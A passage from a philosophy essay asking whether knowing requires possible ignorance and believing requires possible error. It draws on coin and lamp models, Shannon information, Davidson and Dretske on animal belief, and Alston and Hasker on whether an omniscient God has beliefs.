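In TH, there is a head, but Anna does not know this because she sees tails on the left and cannot rule out that both coins show tails.

Ben's column is the same as the column for whether the statement is true. The same would hold for any other statement about the coins, because he knows all and only the truths about them. In symbols, *K* ↔ *p* holds in every situation, where *K* now stands for "Ben knows that *p*". Anyone describing the table could delete "Ben knows that" from the beginning of a sentence without changing the situations in which the sentence is true. A necessarily omniscient being would be in the same position with every statement as Ben is with statements about these coins.

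But there is also a "no" in Ben's column. In TT he does not know that at least one coin shows heads, because neither does. So "Ben knows that at least one coin shows heads" excludes something, namely that both show tails. It does not exclude a situation in which there is a head and Ben has missed it, because the model contains none. The argument therefore needs more than a contrast within the same subject. It needs a contrast in which *p* stays true and only the subject's knowledge changes. (Hacker's first condition lists this possibility separately from the possibility that *p* is false.)

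Anna is in Ben's position with respect to the left coin. In HH and HT, the only situations where it shows heads, she knows that it does. Nobody would conclude from this that she doesn't really know how the left coin lies. One possible explanation is that a real person could have looked away, and the model leaves such situations out.

### A lamp

Suppose a lamp hangs over the table, and Anna can see both coins when it is on and neither when it is off. She can always tell whether it is on. This gives eight situations, since each of the four arrangements of the coins can occur with the lamp on or off.

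With the lamp on, Anna can tell the actual situation from the other seven, so she knows every truth in the model, as Ben did. But "Anna knows that the left coin shows heads" is no longer true in the same situations as "The left coin shows heads". The statement about the coin is true in four of the eight situations, and the statement about Anna is true only in the two of those where the lamp is also on. Someone in the next room who hears that Anna knows which side the left coin shows can infer that the lamp is on, which they could not infer from hearing only which side the coin shows.

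So "knows" still adds something when Anna knows everything, because the lamp could have been off. This counts against the strong form of the principle, which requires her to actually be ignorant of something. The word becomes redundant only if there is no situation in which *p* is true and the subject does not know it.

The lamp creates a difficulty for the ignorance condition. In the model, Anna always notices whether the lamp is on, so when it is on she could not have failed to know that it is. She could, however, have failed to know how the coins lie. The condition would then allow her to know how the coins lie but not that the lamp is on, which seems backwards, because she is in a better position to know about the lamp. A defender can reply that the real Anna might have fallen asleep, so she meets the condition for the lamp too. But it is strange that she should need unreliable eyesight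 and attention in order to know that the lamp is on.

A being that knows every truth but might have missed some is like Anna with the lamp on, and a necessarily omniscient being is like Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, some philosophers want a being worthy of worship to be necessarily omniscient because they think its excellences should not be accidental.

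Even this does not quite make "knows" redundant. If the being might not have existed, there are situations in which the last bus leaves at 10:40 and no such being exists to know it. "God knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40" would then imply that there is a god, while "the last bus leaves at 10:40" would not. For the two statements to be true in exactly the same situations, God has to exist and be omniscient in every situation. Many believers accept both claims, but whether complete knowledge is possible at all is a further question.

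### How much a hearer learns

One can also measure how much "knows" adds. In 1948 the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon introduced a measure by which less likely news carries more information. News that the hearer gave a probability of *P* beforehand carries −log₂ *P* bits, so news with a probability of one half carries one bit.

Suppose that Anna's brother knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40 and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that she knows it too. He gains about 0.15 bits of information (−log₂ 0.9) if he learns that she does, and about 3.3 bits (−log₂ 0.1) if he learns that she doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these give an expected gain of about 0.47 bits. If he had put the chance that she knows at 0.99, the expected gain would be only about 0.08 bits. If he had put it at 1, he would gain nothing by learning that she knows, and he could not learn that she doesn't.

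In this sense, "knows" becomes empty when applied to a being that could not have been ignorant. But the number of bits a sentence carries does not measure its meaning. When Anna's brother raises his probability that she knows when the bus leaves from 0.9 to 0.99, "Anna knows when the bus leaves" becomes less informative to him but does not mean less, so there is no reason to think that its meaning disappears at 1.

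The calculation also assumes that the hearer already knows when the bus leaves. Suppose instead that he thinks it equally likely to leave at any of eight times. If he learns that God knows that it leaves at 10:40, he gains 3 bits, as he would from the timetable. If he learns that Anna knows it, and he still thinks she had a 0.9 chance of knowing the right time, he gains about 3.15 bits, of which 0.15 are about Anna. "God knows that" adds nothing to the 3 bits, but the whole sentence still tells him when the bus leaves.

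Whether a claim is informative depends on what the hearer is unsure about. Someone who is unsure whether there is an omniscient god can learn something from "God knows when the last bus leaves", even if this god exists necessarily and could not have been ignorant. Pupils likewise learn something when they find out that 13 × 13 = 169, although this could not have been false.

The charge of triviality is partly right. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* concludes that the weak form of the principle works only against non-theoretical claims that are true by definition alone. "The omniscient being, if there is one, knows when the last bus leaves" is probably such a claim, but "Whoever made the world knows when the last bus leaves" is not. Even a trivial claim is meaningful, though, because a hearer has to understand it to be certain beforehand that it is true.

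### The same situations but different meanings

If God exists and is omniscient in every situation, then "God knows that *p*" and "*p*" are true in exactly the same situations. It would take a further argument to show that they mean the same, or that "God knows that" means nothing.

That step is doubtful even outside theology. "This triangle has three equal sides" and "This triangle has three equal angles" are true of exactly the same triangles on a flat surface. But they describe different properties, and a pupil who has measured the sides may have no opinion about the angles. So two statements can be logically equivalent (true in exactly the same possible situations) without having the same meaning.

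Unlike "The last bus leaves at 10:40", the sentence "God knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40" is about God. An atheist may believe that the bus leaves at 10:40 and deny that any god knows it. Even if the atheist is necessarily wrong about God, that is not a mistake about the bus. If the two sentences had the same meaning, it would be hard to explain how anyone who understood both could accept one and reject the other.

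The model misses such differences because it distinguishes statements only by the situations in which they are true. "13 × 13 = 169" is true in every situation, including all those Anna cannot tell from the actual one, so in the model she knows it, along with every other truth of mathematics, however difficult. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. It makes "Anna knows that 13 × 13 = 169" true in the same situations as "13 × 13 = 169". This is a fault in the model rather than a fact about the word "knows", since the real Anna may have no idea what 13 × 13 is.

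A defender of the argument could object that a sentence can mention God without attributing anything to God. For example, "This stone is such that the last bus leaves at 10:40" mentions a stone but doesn't describe it. As long as the stone exists, the sentence is true whenever the last bus leaves at 10:40. Perhaps adding "God knows that" to a sentence likewise attributes nothing to God.

This is a fair challenge, and an answer has to say how a god that knows differs from a stone, not just point out that the sentence contains the word "God". If the bus left at 10:50 and Anna asked this god, the god could tell her so, whereas the stone would be unchanged. The god is like Anna in this respect, since she would also give a different answer if she had read a different timetable. In arithmetic the answers could not have been different, but a god that can answer every question about multiplication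 is still unlike a stone, which cannot answer any.

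## Does believing require the possibility of being wrong?

Belief needs separate treatment because, unlike knowledge, it can be false. The natural requirement for believing is therefore that the subject can have false beliefs (the error condition), rather than that the subject might have lacked the belief.

What Anna believes about the bus could have been false, because the company could have chosen another time. It doesn't follow that she could have been wrong, since she might not then have believed that the bus was at 10:40. If *B* stands for "*S* believes that *p*", the claim that *p* could have been false is ◇¬*p*, and the claim that *S* could have believed it falsely is ◇(*B* ∧ ¬*p*). Someone whose beliefs changed whenever the timetable did could believe things that might have been false without being able to be wrong about them. William Alston thought that beliefs are by nature capable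 of being false, but this claim needs an argument. Probably the best-known arguments for it come from two American philosophers, Donald Davidson and Fred Dretske.

### Surprise

Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching would rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson (1975) grants in *Thought and Talk* that it is easy to credit the dog with such a belief, but says that doing so smacks of anthropomorphism.

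In *Rational Animals*, Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. He also doubts that the dog could take anything to be a tree unless it had many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He admits that this suggests only that there cannot be much thought without language.

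His main argument is meant to show that there cannot be any. He presents it in two steps, but it is easier to follow in four:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them was false.
2. Being surprised in this way means having a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.
3. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so anyone with the concept of belief has the idea of a truth that does not depend on what they think.
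4. Only creatures that communicate in language have this idea.

Davidson gives the example of believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding nothing. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he found, not just stop believing in the coin. He claims that any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to such surprises. He does not claim that people think about their beliefs whenever they have them.

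The last step is the least secure. Two people who talk to each other, and sometimes disagree, have to be thinking about the same things, so they must have the idea of a world they share. Language is therefore enough for having that idea. Davidson uses an analogy to suggest that it is also necessary. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay, but would need a second position to work out how far away it was. Davidson thinks that a second speaker similarly helps to fix what each person's thoughts are about. He admits that he does not know how to prove that language is the only way to have the idea of a shared world.

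A story Davidson takes from Donald Weiss suggests that there might be. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, grows up alone and without language. He heats a piece of metal, fails to hammer it out, paces about, and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson accepts that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thinks about them. So Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised, and it is hard to see any reason to do so apart from his theory.

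### Dogs and babies

Davidson holds that creatures without language, including week-old babies, have no beliefs. The obvious objection is that we successfully explain what dogs do by saying what they want and believe, and have no practical alternative. Davidson replies with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its movements than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. This observer might be justified but would be wrong, since the missile moves as it does because its designers had the desire and the beliefs.

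The reply shows that a useful explanation can be false. But we know that the explanation of the missile's behavior is false because we have a better one. Davidson concedes that we often have no better explanation for animals, and that many animals behave much more like us than missiles do. His argument that the dog has no beliefs therefore depends on the four steps.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a believer needs the concept of belief. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls Davidson's defence of this claim, and of the link with language, unconvincing and too compressed. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also finds the argument for the claim uncompelling, though it finds some other arguments inspired by Davidson illuminating.

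Young children are an awkward case for Davidson even after they learn to talk. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When the experimenters asked where Maxi would look for it, the youngest children, who were three or had just turned four, mostly pointed to where the chocolate now was. These children seem to believe plenty of things, including that the chocolate has moved. If they lack the concept of a false belief, having beliefs does not require it. Davidson could reply that a simpler grasp of error is enough, like the one a child shows by looking into an empty cupboard and saying "not there". But a dog that finds no cat in the oak and runs to the maple may have that grasp too.

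Even if Davidson is right that believers must have the idea of a mistake, it does not follow that they must be able to make one. The cautious subject, which forms a view only when it cannot be mistaken, could watch Anna waiting at 11:05 for a bus that left at 10:40 and understand that she is wrong. Davidson might object that this subject can never be surprised in the way he was about the coin. But he says that communicating in language is enough to show that someone grasps the difference between what is believed and what is so, and the cautious subject could tell Anna that her bus has gone.

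Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, sets the stronger requirement that believers recognise that they may be wrong. Even this does not quite exclude the cautious subject, which may have no view about whether it is infallible and so can admit that, for all it knows, it might be wrong.

### A fuel gauge

Dretske asks how a state inside a creature or a machine can be about anything. His answer also involves error, but it does not require the creature to understand error.

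In the fuel gauge on Anna's bus, a float in the tank controls an electric current, which moves a needle on the dashboard. While everything works, the needle points to half only when the tank is half full. In Dretske's terms, the needle's position *indicates* that the tank is half full, as smoke indicates fire. According to Stich's *Building Belief* (1990), a commentary on Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), one state indicates another only if the first would not have occurred without the second. So if the needle's position indicates that the tank is half full, the tank is half full. In this respect indication is like knowledge, which cannot be false either.

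Now suppose that the float sticks at half and the tank runs dry. The needle still points to half and still indicates how strong the current is and where the float is, but it no longer indicates that the tank is half full. If the gauge did nothing more than indicate, it would not have gone wrong, but would only have stopped carrying information about the fuel. One could even say that the needle's position had always meant "the tank is half full or the float is stuck", which was true all along. A gauge that is infallible in this sense would be easy to make but useless to the driver.

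To explain how the gauge can be wrong, Dretske adds that it has a function. The manufacturer put it there to show how much fuel is in the tank, and it represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske had made the same point in *Misrepresentation* (1986) with a doorbell. As Feser (2010) explains, we count the ring of a faulty bell as meaning that someone has pressed the button, because telling us this is what the bell is for. The gauge can now be in three different conditions while its needle points to half:

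| Float | Tank | What the needle indicates about the fuel | What the needle represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | half full | that the tank is half full | that the tank is half full, which is true |
| stuck | half full | nothing | that the tank is half full, which is true by luck |
| stuck | empty | nothing | that the tank is half full, which is false |

These resemble knowledge, lucky true belief and false belief. Dretske concludes that a system's getting things right amounts to something only if the system can also get them wrong. In a passage from *Explaining Behavior*, which Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, he says that only such a system has "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning".

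### Functions without designers

The gauge gets its function from people, who already have beliefs. To explain belief this way, Dretske needs functions that do not come from anyone's purposes. In *Misrepresentation* he considers marine bacteria that contain magnets and are poisoned by oxygen. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria there that swim north along it reach the mud at the bottom, where there is little oxygen. Presumably the magnets evolved because they had this effect. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacteria may swim up and die, and it is natural to say that their magnets have misled them about where the safe water is.

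David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the idea to monkeys, which respond to one alarm call by running into the trees, to another by looking up, and to a third by looking down. On this account, a call is true if what the other monkeys do in response helps them survive. So the first call is true if there is a leopard nearby and false if there isn't.

Functions can also come from learning, which is how Dretske explains belief. As Stich describes it, a rat in a box gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on. With training, this state comes to cause the rat to press the bar because of what the state indicates. The state's function is now to indicate that the light is on, so it represents the light. Since it also guides what the rat does, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief".

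Stich objects that the same state indicates many other things, including that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. He sees no way of deciding which of these the state has the function of indicating, so it is uncertain when the rat is wrong. If the light comes on while the food dispenser is empty, the state is correct if it represents the light but mistaken if it represents the availability of food. Dretske was aware of a similar problem with the bacteria. If the magnets' function is to indicate only the direction of the magnetic field around them, they are right even when the bar magnet leads the bacteria to their death.

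Davidson would not count any of these cases as believing. He imagines a robot built to survive in a hostile environment, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. It can make mistakes, but only from its designers' point of view. Similarly, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken the poison for food, because it never classified the poison as anything. The main disagreement between the two philosophers is over whether an error has to be one from the creature's own point of view, as Davidson thinks, or whether a state is in error whenever it fails to do its job, as Dretske thinks. Davidson's standard seems closer to what people mean by a mistaken belief, but Dretske's is easier to apply to animals and babies.

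Dretske's claim that representing requires the capacity to get things wrong faces a further difficulty. Suppose engineers improve the fuel gauge so that the display goes blank whenever the float sticks. If this check cannot fail, the gauge can never show a false reading. But when it is working and shows half, it surely still represents the tank as half full. It would be odd if engineers had to leave some risk of a false reading in a gauge for its correct readings to mean anything.

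Dretske could reply that no real check is perfect. This is true, but it does not explain why the imperfection should affect what the reading means. The gauge's function already determines that a reading would be false if it did not match the fuel in the tank. So Dretske's argument supports the claim that a representation needs a standard by which it would be right or wrong. The possibility of failing to meet that standard is good evidence that the standard exists, but it is probably not what makes something a representation.

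### What has to be capable of going wrong

The error condition requires that a believer be able to have false beliefs. A stricter requirement is that each belief could itself be false. Another, which seems looser, is that the belief comes from a kind of mechanism that could malfunction.

The strict requirement fails because some beliefs cannot be false. Suppose Anna believes that she has at least one belief. Then she has a belief, so she is right. In symbols, *B* → *p* holds necessarily when *p* is "Anna has at least one belief", so ◇(*B* ∧ ¬*p*) is false. Davidson relies on something similar when he says that nobody can doubt that thought exists, because a doubt is a thought. In *Externalisms*, he accordingly says only that the truth of our beliefs depends, "with few exceptions", on matters independent of us.

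Anna's state seems to be a real belief, though one could insist that it isn't. Some philosophers, such as Paul Churchland, have argued that there are no beliefs and that science will replace the whole idea. If Anna read Churchland and was convinced, and Ben later talked her out of it, she would have changed her mind and could give her reasons. It is hard to see what her new view, that there are beliefs, would lack that her view about the bus has. Anna can also believe that 13 × 13 = 169, which could not have been false.

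In both examples, Anna could have been wrong about the question, but only by giving a different answer. While she agreed with Churchland, she believed that she had no beliefs, which is false whenever anyone believes it. A pupil can also be wrong about multiplication by thinking that 13 × 13 is 196, unless Hacker is right that no one can believe such a thing.

These examples do not refute the error condition, because Anna can be wrong about other things, such as the bus. A counterexample would have to be a believer that could not be wrong about anything, and the cautious subject is one only if its views are beliefs. Davidson's claim that beliefs come in large networks does not show that such a believer is impossible. If the claim is true, Anna could not believe that she has beliefs unless she believed much else, and most of that could be false. But Davidson argues that error depends on truth,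 since the more mistakes people make, the more they must have right for the mistakes to have any content. He does not argue that people must be able to get something wrong in order to have anything right.

The requirement about mechanisms is also compatible with the belief that cannot be false, since the brain that produces it can go wrong. Under this requirement, a fuel gauge that never sticks can still represent the fuel, because other gauges of the same kind do stick. But the result depends on how broadly one defines the kind. The improved gauge meets the requirement if it is classed with fuel gauges in general, but not if it is classed only with gauges that have a perfect check, since its display can go blank but cannot be false.

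Error can also occur without malfunction. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that objects have no colours, although they look coloured to everyone. If so, our colour vision is always wrong in the same way, even when our eyes and brains are working properly. Mendelovici argues that theories like Dretske's have difficulty allowing for this. Requiring a mechanism that could malfunction is therefore a different condition from requiring possible error, rather than a weaker version of it, and a defender of the error condition cannot simply substitute one for the other.

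### When knowledge fails

Another way to connect belief with error is to think of belief as what remains when knowledge fails, or what Hacker calls a "fall-back position". If someone asks Anna when the last bus leaves and she correctly says 10:40, people will usually say that she knew. If she is wrong, they will say that she thought she knew, or believed it left then. Hacker compares this with trying. If Anna waves to attract the driver's attention and he sees her, she has attracted it, but if he doesn't, she has only tried to.

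Hacker does not conclude that a subject that never failed would have no beliefs, though this picture might seem to imply it, and he leaves open whether knowing includes believing. He lists differences in how we use the two words. We ask how someone knows something but why they believe it. We can say that Anna knows when the bus leaves, but "Anna believes when the bus leaves" is not grammatical English. She can believe something passionately or foolishly, but she cannot know it passionately or foolishly. These differences are good evidence that knowledge is not a kind of belief in the way that an oak is a kind of tree, but they do not show that someone could know something without believing it.

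If Grice is right that someone who succeeds without difficulty has still tried, the comparison with trying suggests that believing does not require the possibility of being wrong. Likewise, "Anna believes that the bus leaves at 10:40" may suggest that she does not know it, but a speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "and in fact she knows it does".

Timothy Williamson also starts from knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge as belief with something added, and instead explain belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it. Believing something without knowing it is then "a kind of botched knowing". When Anna has last year's timetable, she plans her evening around the bus leaving at 11:10 and tells her friends it leaves then, just as she would if she knew.

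A subject whose attempts to know always succeeded would still treat what it knew as known. On Williamson's account, it would therefore have beliefs, all of which would be knowledge. One could conclude that it had no beliefs only by holding, as the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard did, that knowing excludes believing. But then the subject could still have knowledge, because the requirement that believers can be wrong would rule out its knowledge only if knowing includes believing.

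We would admittedly have less use for the word "believes" in describing a subject that was always right. Anna runs for the stop at 10:35 because she believes that the bus leaves at 10:40, and this explains her running whether or not she is right. We need such explanations because people also act on false beliefs. If Anna were always right, we could explain everything she did by what she knew, and we would seldom have reason to mention her beliefs.

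## Can an all-knowing being have beliefs, or think at all?

Philosophers argued about whether God thinks or knows as we do long before they argued about whether God has beliefs. Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, gave one of the most extreme answers, holding in *The Guide of the Perplexed* that God's knowledge and ours have only the name in common. God knows many things in a single act, knows things that do not exist yet, and does not change when those things change. Our knowledge is not like that. Maimonides thinks that to call God knowing is really to deny that God is ignorant. He adds that we can deny a property even of something that could never have it, as when we say that a wall does not see. But a wall is not ignorant either, so denying that God is ignorant does not seem to distinguish God from a wall. Later in the book he compares God to the maker of a water clock,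 who knows how it will run because he designed it, while other people have to learn this by watching it. That comparison helps only if God's knowledge has more than the name in common with the clockmaker's.

Thomas Aquinas, who had read Maimonides, argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that if such words had unrelated senses, nobody could reason from created things to conclusions about God. He thought that they apply to God by analogy, as people call both an animal and its medicine healthy. But he thought God knows things very differently from us. Someone who understands what a human being is does not thereby understand everything true of human beings, and has to put these truths together one at a time, joining a subject to a predicate. God understands each thing, and whatever anyone could say about it, in one simple act, without composing propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of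 Philosophy, Aquinas also denied that God thinks of one thing after another or deduces conclusions from premises.

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) is closer to Maimonides. Spinoza writes that if intellect belonged to God's essence, it would resemble ours only in name, as the constellation called the Dog resembles a barking dog. He reasons that our intellect comes after the things it understands, or exists alongside them, whereas God comes before all things as their cause. Scholars disagree about whether he accepts this view himself or is only telling his opponents what they ought to say, because he later calls the human mind part of God's infinite intellect.

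In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Demea holds that God is perfectly simple and never changes. Cleanthes, who thinks God's mind resembles a human one, answers that a mind without distinct and successive thoughts has no reason, will or feeling, and is "no mind at all". He calls people who believe in such a God atheists without knowing it.

Immanuel Kant agreed that God does not think, but still attributed knowledge to God. For Kant, thinking means bringing things under general concepts, which we need because things reach us only through the senses. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he says that thinking always shows limits, so all God's knowledge must be intuition, by which he means immediate awareness.

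Maimonides and perhaps Spinoza therefore accept something like the conclusion that God knows nothing in the ordinary sense of "know". But they argue for it from God's unity or from God's role as a cause, and neither says that knowing requires the possibility of ignorance. Cleanthes objects to a God that is simple and unchanging, but an all-knowing being need not be either. For example, its thoughts would change every few minutes if it kept track of which bus was leaving now. Kant is closest to the modern debate, because he denies that God thinks but says that God knows.

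### Two short arguments against divine beliefs

Most of that debate concerns *Does God Have Beliefs?* (1986), in which the American philosopher William Alston argues that God has no beliefs. By the 1980s his colleagues routinely attributed beliefs to God, because they thought that knowledge was true belief with something added.

If Aquinas is right that God's knowledge does not divide into propositions, then God has no beliefs, because every belief is a belief that something is so. Alston compares such knowledge to our first glimpse of a scene, before we pick out separate facts, such as the table being darker than the chair. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because our glimpse contains less than the description we go on to give, whereas God's awareness would have to contain more than any description. For most of the article, he assumes instead that God does know separate facts.

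Alston first sets aside an easy argument that God has no beliefs. Someone upstairs asks about a noise in the kitchen, and the person there answers, "I believe the tap is leaking." The first person asks why she can't see whether it is. This suggests that "I believe" partly means "I do not know". If it did, God would have no beliefs, since God knows whatever God accepts. But Alston thinks that this may be only a conversational implication of the kind Grice described, not part of the phrase's meaning. Philosophers also use "believe" in a wider sense, for accepting a proposition whether or not one knows it. People who believe something in this sense are typically ready to assert it and to act as though it were true. Alston takes his opponents to be using the word this way.

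He then sets out an argument much closer to the error condition. We have the word "believe" because people sometimes accept things without knowing them, as Anna does when she has last year's timetable. We would not need the word for a subject that never did this, and still less for one that could not. The argument's conclusion is that "believe" would then have no point and so would not apply to such a subject.

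Alston rejects this because, as Grice and Searle would also say, a statement can be true even when there is no point in making it. His closest parallel is with purposes. We distinguish what people intend from what they do because they sometimes fail, or are too lazy or frightened to try. God never fails or loses heart, but could still have acted for a purpose, for example by bringing about the fall of Jerusalem to punish the Judaeans.

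This parallel will convince most people who believe in God, but Spinoza denied that God acts for purposes. He argued that whoever acts for a purpose wants something they lack. Spinoza at least gives a reason to think that having a purpose involves a lack. The argument about "believe" gives only a reason why we have the word, and that reason need not limit what the word is true of.

Alston also mentions an argument about duty. Some philosophers think that a belief is justified if the believer has broken no intellectual duty in holding it. Perhaps God has no duties, because a principle can guide only a being that has, or might have, some tendency to break it. If so, God's knowledge could not be true belief with this kind of justification. This argument has the same form as the one from the ignorance condition, with duty in place of knowledge. Alston does not pursue it, because he would need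 a similar argument for every other account of what turns true belief into knowledge, and he doubts that this would always work.

### Knowledge as awareness

His own argument relies on an older idea of knowledge, which he finds in Descartes and Locke, that to know a fact is to be immediately aware of it. H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher whom Alston quotes, described knowledge as the situation in which a fact is directly present to consciousness. Suppose Anna sees the last bus pulling away. If her knowledge consists in the presence of that fact to her mind, she could not be in the same state unless the bus were pulling away. But she could have the same belief that the bus is leaving even if it were not.

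The argument then has four premises:

1. Immediate awareness of facts is the most perfect kind of knowledge, because nothing comes between the knower and the fact that might distort it.
2. God is perfect, and so has the most perfect kind of knowledge.
3. Immediate awareness of facts does not involve belief.
4. If God had beliefs, they would be parts of God's knowledge.

Alston concludes that God has no beliefs, because God knows facts simply by being aware of them. Alston accepts that most human knowledge is different. Anna has known for years that 2 + 2 = 4, but that fact is seldom present to her mind, and facts about ancient Rome or the structure of atoms never are. Humans therefore have to rely on beliefs. Since God could be aware of every fact all the time, Alston thinks that attributing this inferior kind of knowledge to God is unjustified at best and blasphemous at worst.

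Philosophers have most often doubted the third premise. To be aware that the bus is red, Anna seems to need the concept of red and to take the bus to be red, and taking it to be red is already a judgement or belief. Alston finds this objection sound for human beings, and even allows that God may have to apply the concept of red to be aware that the bus is red. But he argues that if a belief has to be something that could be false, God would still not have one, because God is infallible.

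This answer depends on something very like the error condition. Alston has a good reason to say that God's judgements could not be false, but unless every belief could be false, it does not follow that they are not beliefs. He admits in a footnote that some beliefs could not be false, such as his belief that he believes something. He attributes this to that belief's special subject matter, and says that nothing about belief in general guarantees its truth. But God's judgements could likewise be states of a kind that is often false in other subjects, and God's nature could ensure that they are never false in God. Alston rejected the argument that "believe" loses its point for an infallible subject, but he gives no better reason for withholding the word.

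He has further arguments, based on different accounts of belief. If believing is assenting to a proposition, it would be a charade for God, who already has all the facts in full view. If it involves a mental picture or map of how things are, God does not need one, because we use maps to deal with what is absent and nothing is absent from God. These arguments also appeal to pointlessness, but they are better than the one he rejects because they concern what God would have a reason to do or have, rather than what we would have a reason to say. Still, people do not usually assent to what they see in order to achieve anything. When Anna sees the bus leave, for example, she cannot help accepting that it has left.

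The account of belief as a disposition is harder for Alston to deal with. Suppose that God was disposed to send plagues on Egypt unless Pharaoh freed the Israelites. This looks like part of believing that the Israelites were captives. Alston replies that God's knowledge is enough to explain the disposition, without adding a belief. But he describes belief in the wide sense as acceptance, which typically shows itself in a readiness to assert something and to act on it. A God who tells Moses that the Israelites are captives, and acts accordingly, shows both. Alston can insist that acceptance is a further state behind the readiness, and that God has awareness in its place. Anyone who thinks that the readiness itself is the belief will conclude that God has beliefs, and that for God they come with knowledge.

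Even if Alston is right, he does not support the argument that a god who could not be ignorant knows nothing. His God is necessarily omniscient, so on his view knowing does not require the possibility of not knowing. Someone who holds the common view that knowing includes believing also cannot use his conclusion that God has no beliefs to show that God has no knowledge. Alston reaches that conclusion by arguing that God has a kind of knowledge that does not include belief, and anyone who thinks there is no such kind has to reject his argument.

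### Yesterday's belief about tonight's bus

Alston thinks it matters which word we use, because of an old problem about freedom. Nelson Pike argued in 1965 that if God believes in advance what people will do, they cannot do otherwise. Suppose that yesterday God believed that Anna would catch tonight's last bus. If she can still miss it, then she can do something that would mean that yesterday God did not exist, had a false belief, or believed something else. Pike thought that nobody has any of these powers over the past.

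Alston replies that the problem is much less serious if God knew that Anna would catch the bus but did not believe it. Nobody can know that she catches it unless she does, so the fact that God knew it yesterday is partly a fact about tonight. By catching the bus, Anna helps to determine what God knew. Philosophers call this a soft fact about yesterday, while a hard fact about yesterday was complete when the day ended. If someone offered Anna a job yesterday, that is a hard fact, but it is a soft fact that the offer came two weeks before she turned it down. A belief seems to be a hard fact, because what Anna's brother believed yesterday does not depend on what she does tonight. Some philosophers answer that God's beliefs would be soft facts too, since they could not have been false. Alston doesn't try to settle this, and claims only that Pike's argument is considerably stronger when it concerns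 beliefs.

Alston sees a similar advantage in Aquinas's view. Norman Kretzmann had argued that an unchanging God cannot know what is happening now, because what is happening now keeps changing. Alston answers that if God is aware of the whole of reality without dividing it into propositions, nobody can point to a proposition containing the word "now" that God has missed.

These are advantages for people who believe in both an all-knowing God and human freedom, or in an unchanging God, but they are not evidence about what belief is.

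### What can be present to God

William Hasker, another American philosopher of religion, remarks in *Yes, God has Beliefs!* (1988) that most ordinary believers would side with Alston and find it strange and objectionable to say that God believes things, because God knows them. Hasker nevertheless argues that God has beliefs, and *Probing the mind of God* (Jackson and Mooney, 2022) describes his argument, which is about time. If God exists in time, God can be directly aware only of what exists now. The past and the future do not exist, so God needs mental representations to know about them. God would then have representations of the present as well. Hasker thinks nothing is gained by supposing that the representations are missing only at the present instant, "like a line with just a single point missing".

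One possible answer to him is that the past and the future exist just as the present does. Another is that God is outside time. *Atemporality and the mode of divine knowledge* (1993) defends Alston's account and concludes from it that a God who knows all facts by direct awareness has to be timeless. Cleanthes would then repeat his objection that a mind without successive thoughts is not a mind.

Jackson and Mooney suggest a third answer, on which God is in time and only the present exists. Even then, the truth of the proposition "Abraham Lincoln was tall" is a present fact, and God could be directly aware of it. This answer avoids representations, but it weakens the case for calling direct awareness the best kind of knowledge. Alston praised direct awareness because the known fact is itself present to the knower, whereas here only the truth of a proposition about Lincoln's height is present,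 not the height itself.

George Mavrodes objected in 1988 that if God knew things by direct awareness, God's knowledge would depend on the world. God would know that the bus left because the bus left, and Mavrodes thought that nothing about God should depend on what is not divine. He suggested that God knows things by inference instead. Aquinas had denied this, and Cotta had said that a god has no need of reason. Jackson and Mooney answer Mavrodes that if the world depends on God, then God's knowledge ultimately depends only on God and God's activity.

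Another difficulty, which Travis Dickinson raises in *God knows* (2017), is that being aware of something may not be enough for knowing it. Babies, and adults who glimpse something at the edge of their vision, seem to be aware of things without knowing what they are aware of. Dickinson therefore proposes that God is acquainted with a fact, a corresponding thought or belief, and the correspondence between them. When Anna catches the bus, God is aware of her catching it, believes that she has caught it, and is aware that the belief fits the fact. On this account, God has beliefs that are guaranteed to be true, which the error condition rules out.

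Saeedimehr (2020), in *Divine knowledge as direct awareness*, defends Alston. On his view, as Jackson and Mooney report it, babies and adults fail to know in these cases because they perceive the facts through imperfect sense organs. God's awareness has no such defect, so it may be enough for knowledge. Jackson and Mooney think this is hard to decide, because none of us has ever been perfectly aware of a fact. But not all of Dickinson's cases seem to be due to poor senses. A baby with excellent eyesight who stares at a timetable still does not know when the bus leaves. However, the baby is aware of the print, not of the fact that the bus leaves at 10:40. If being aware of that fact involves understanding what it is for a bus to leave, the baby isn't aware of it, and Alston's account does not imply that the baby knows it.

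### Degrees of confidence

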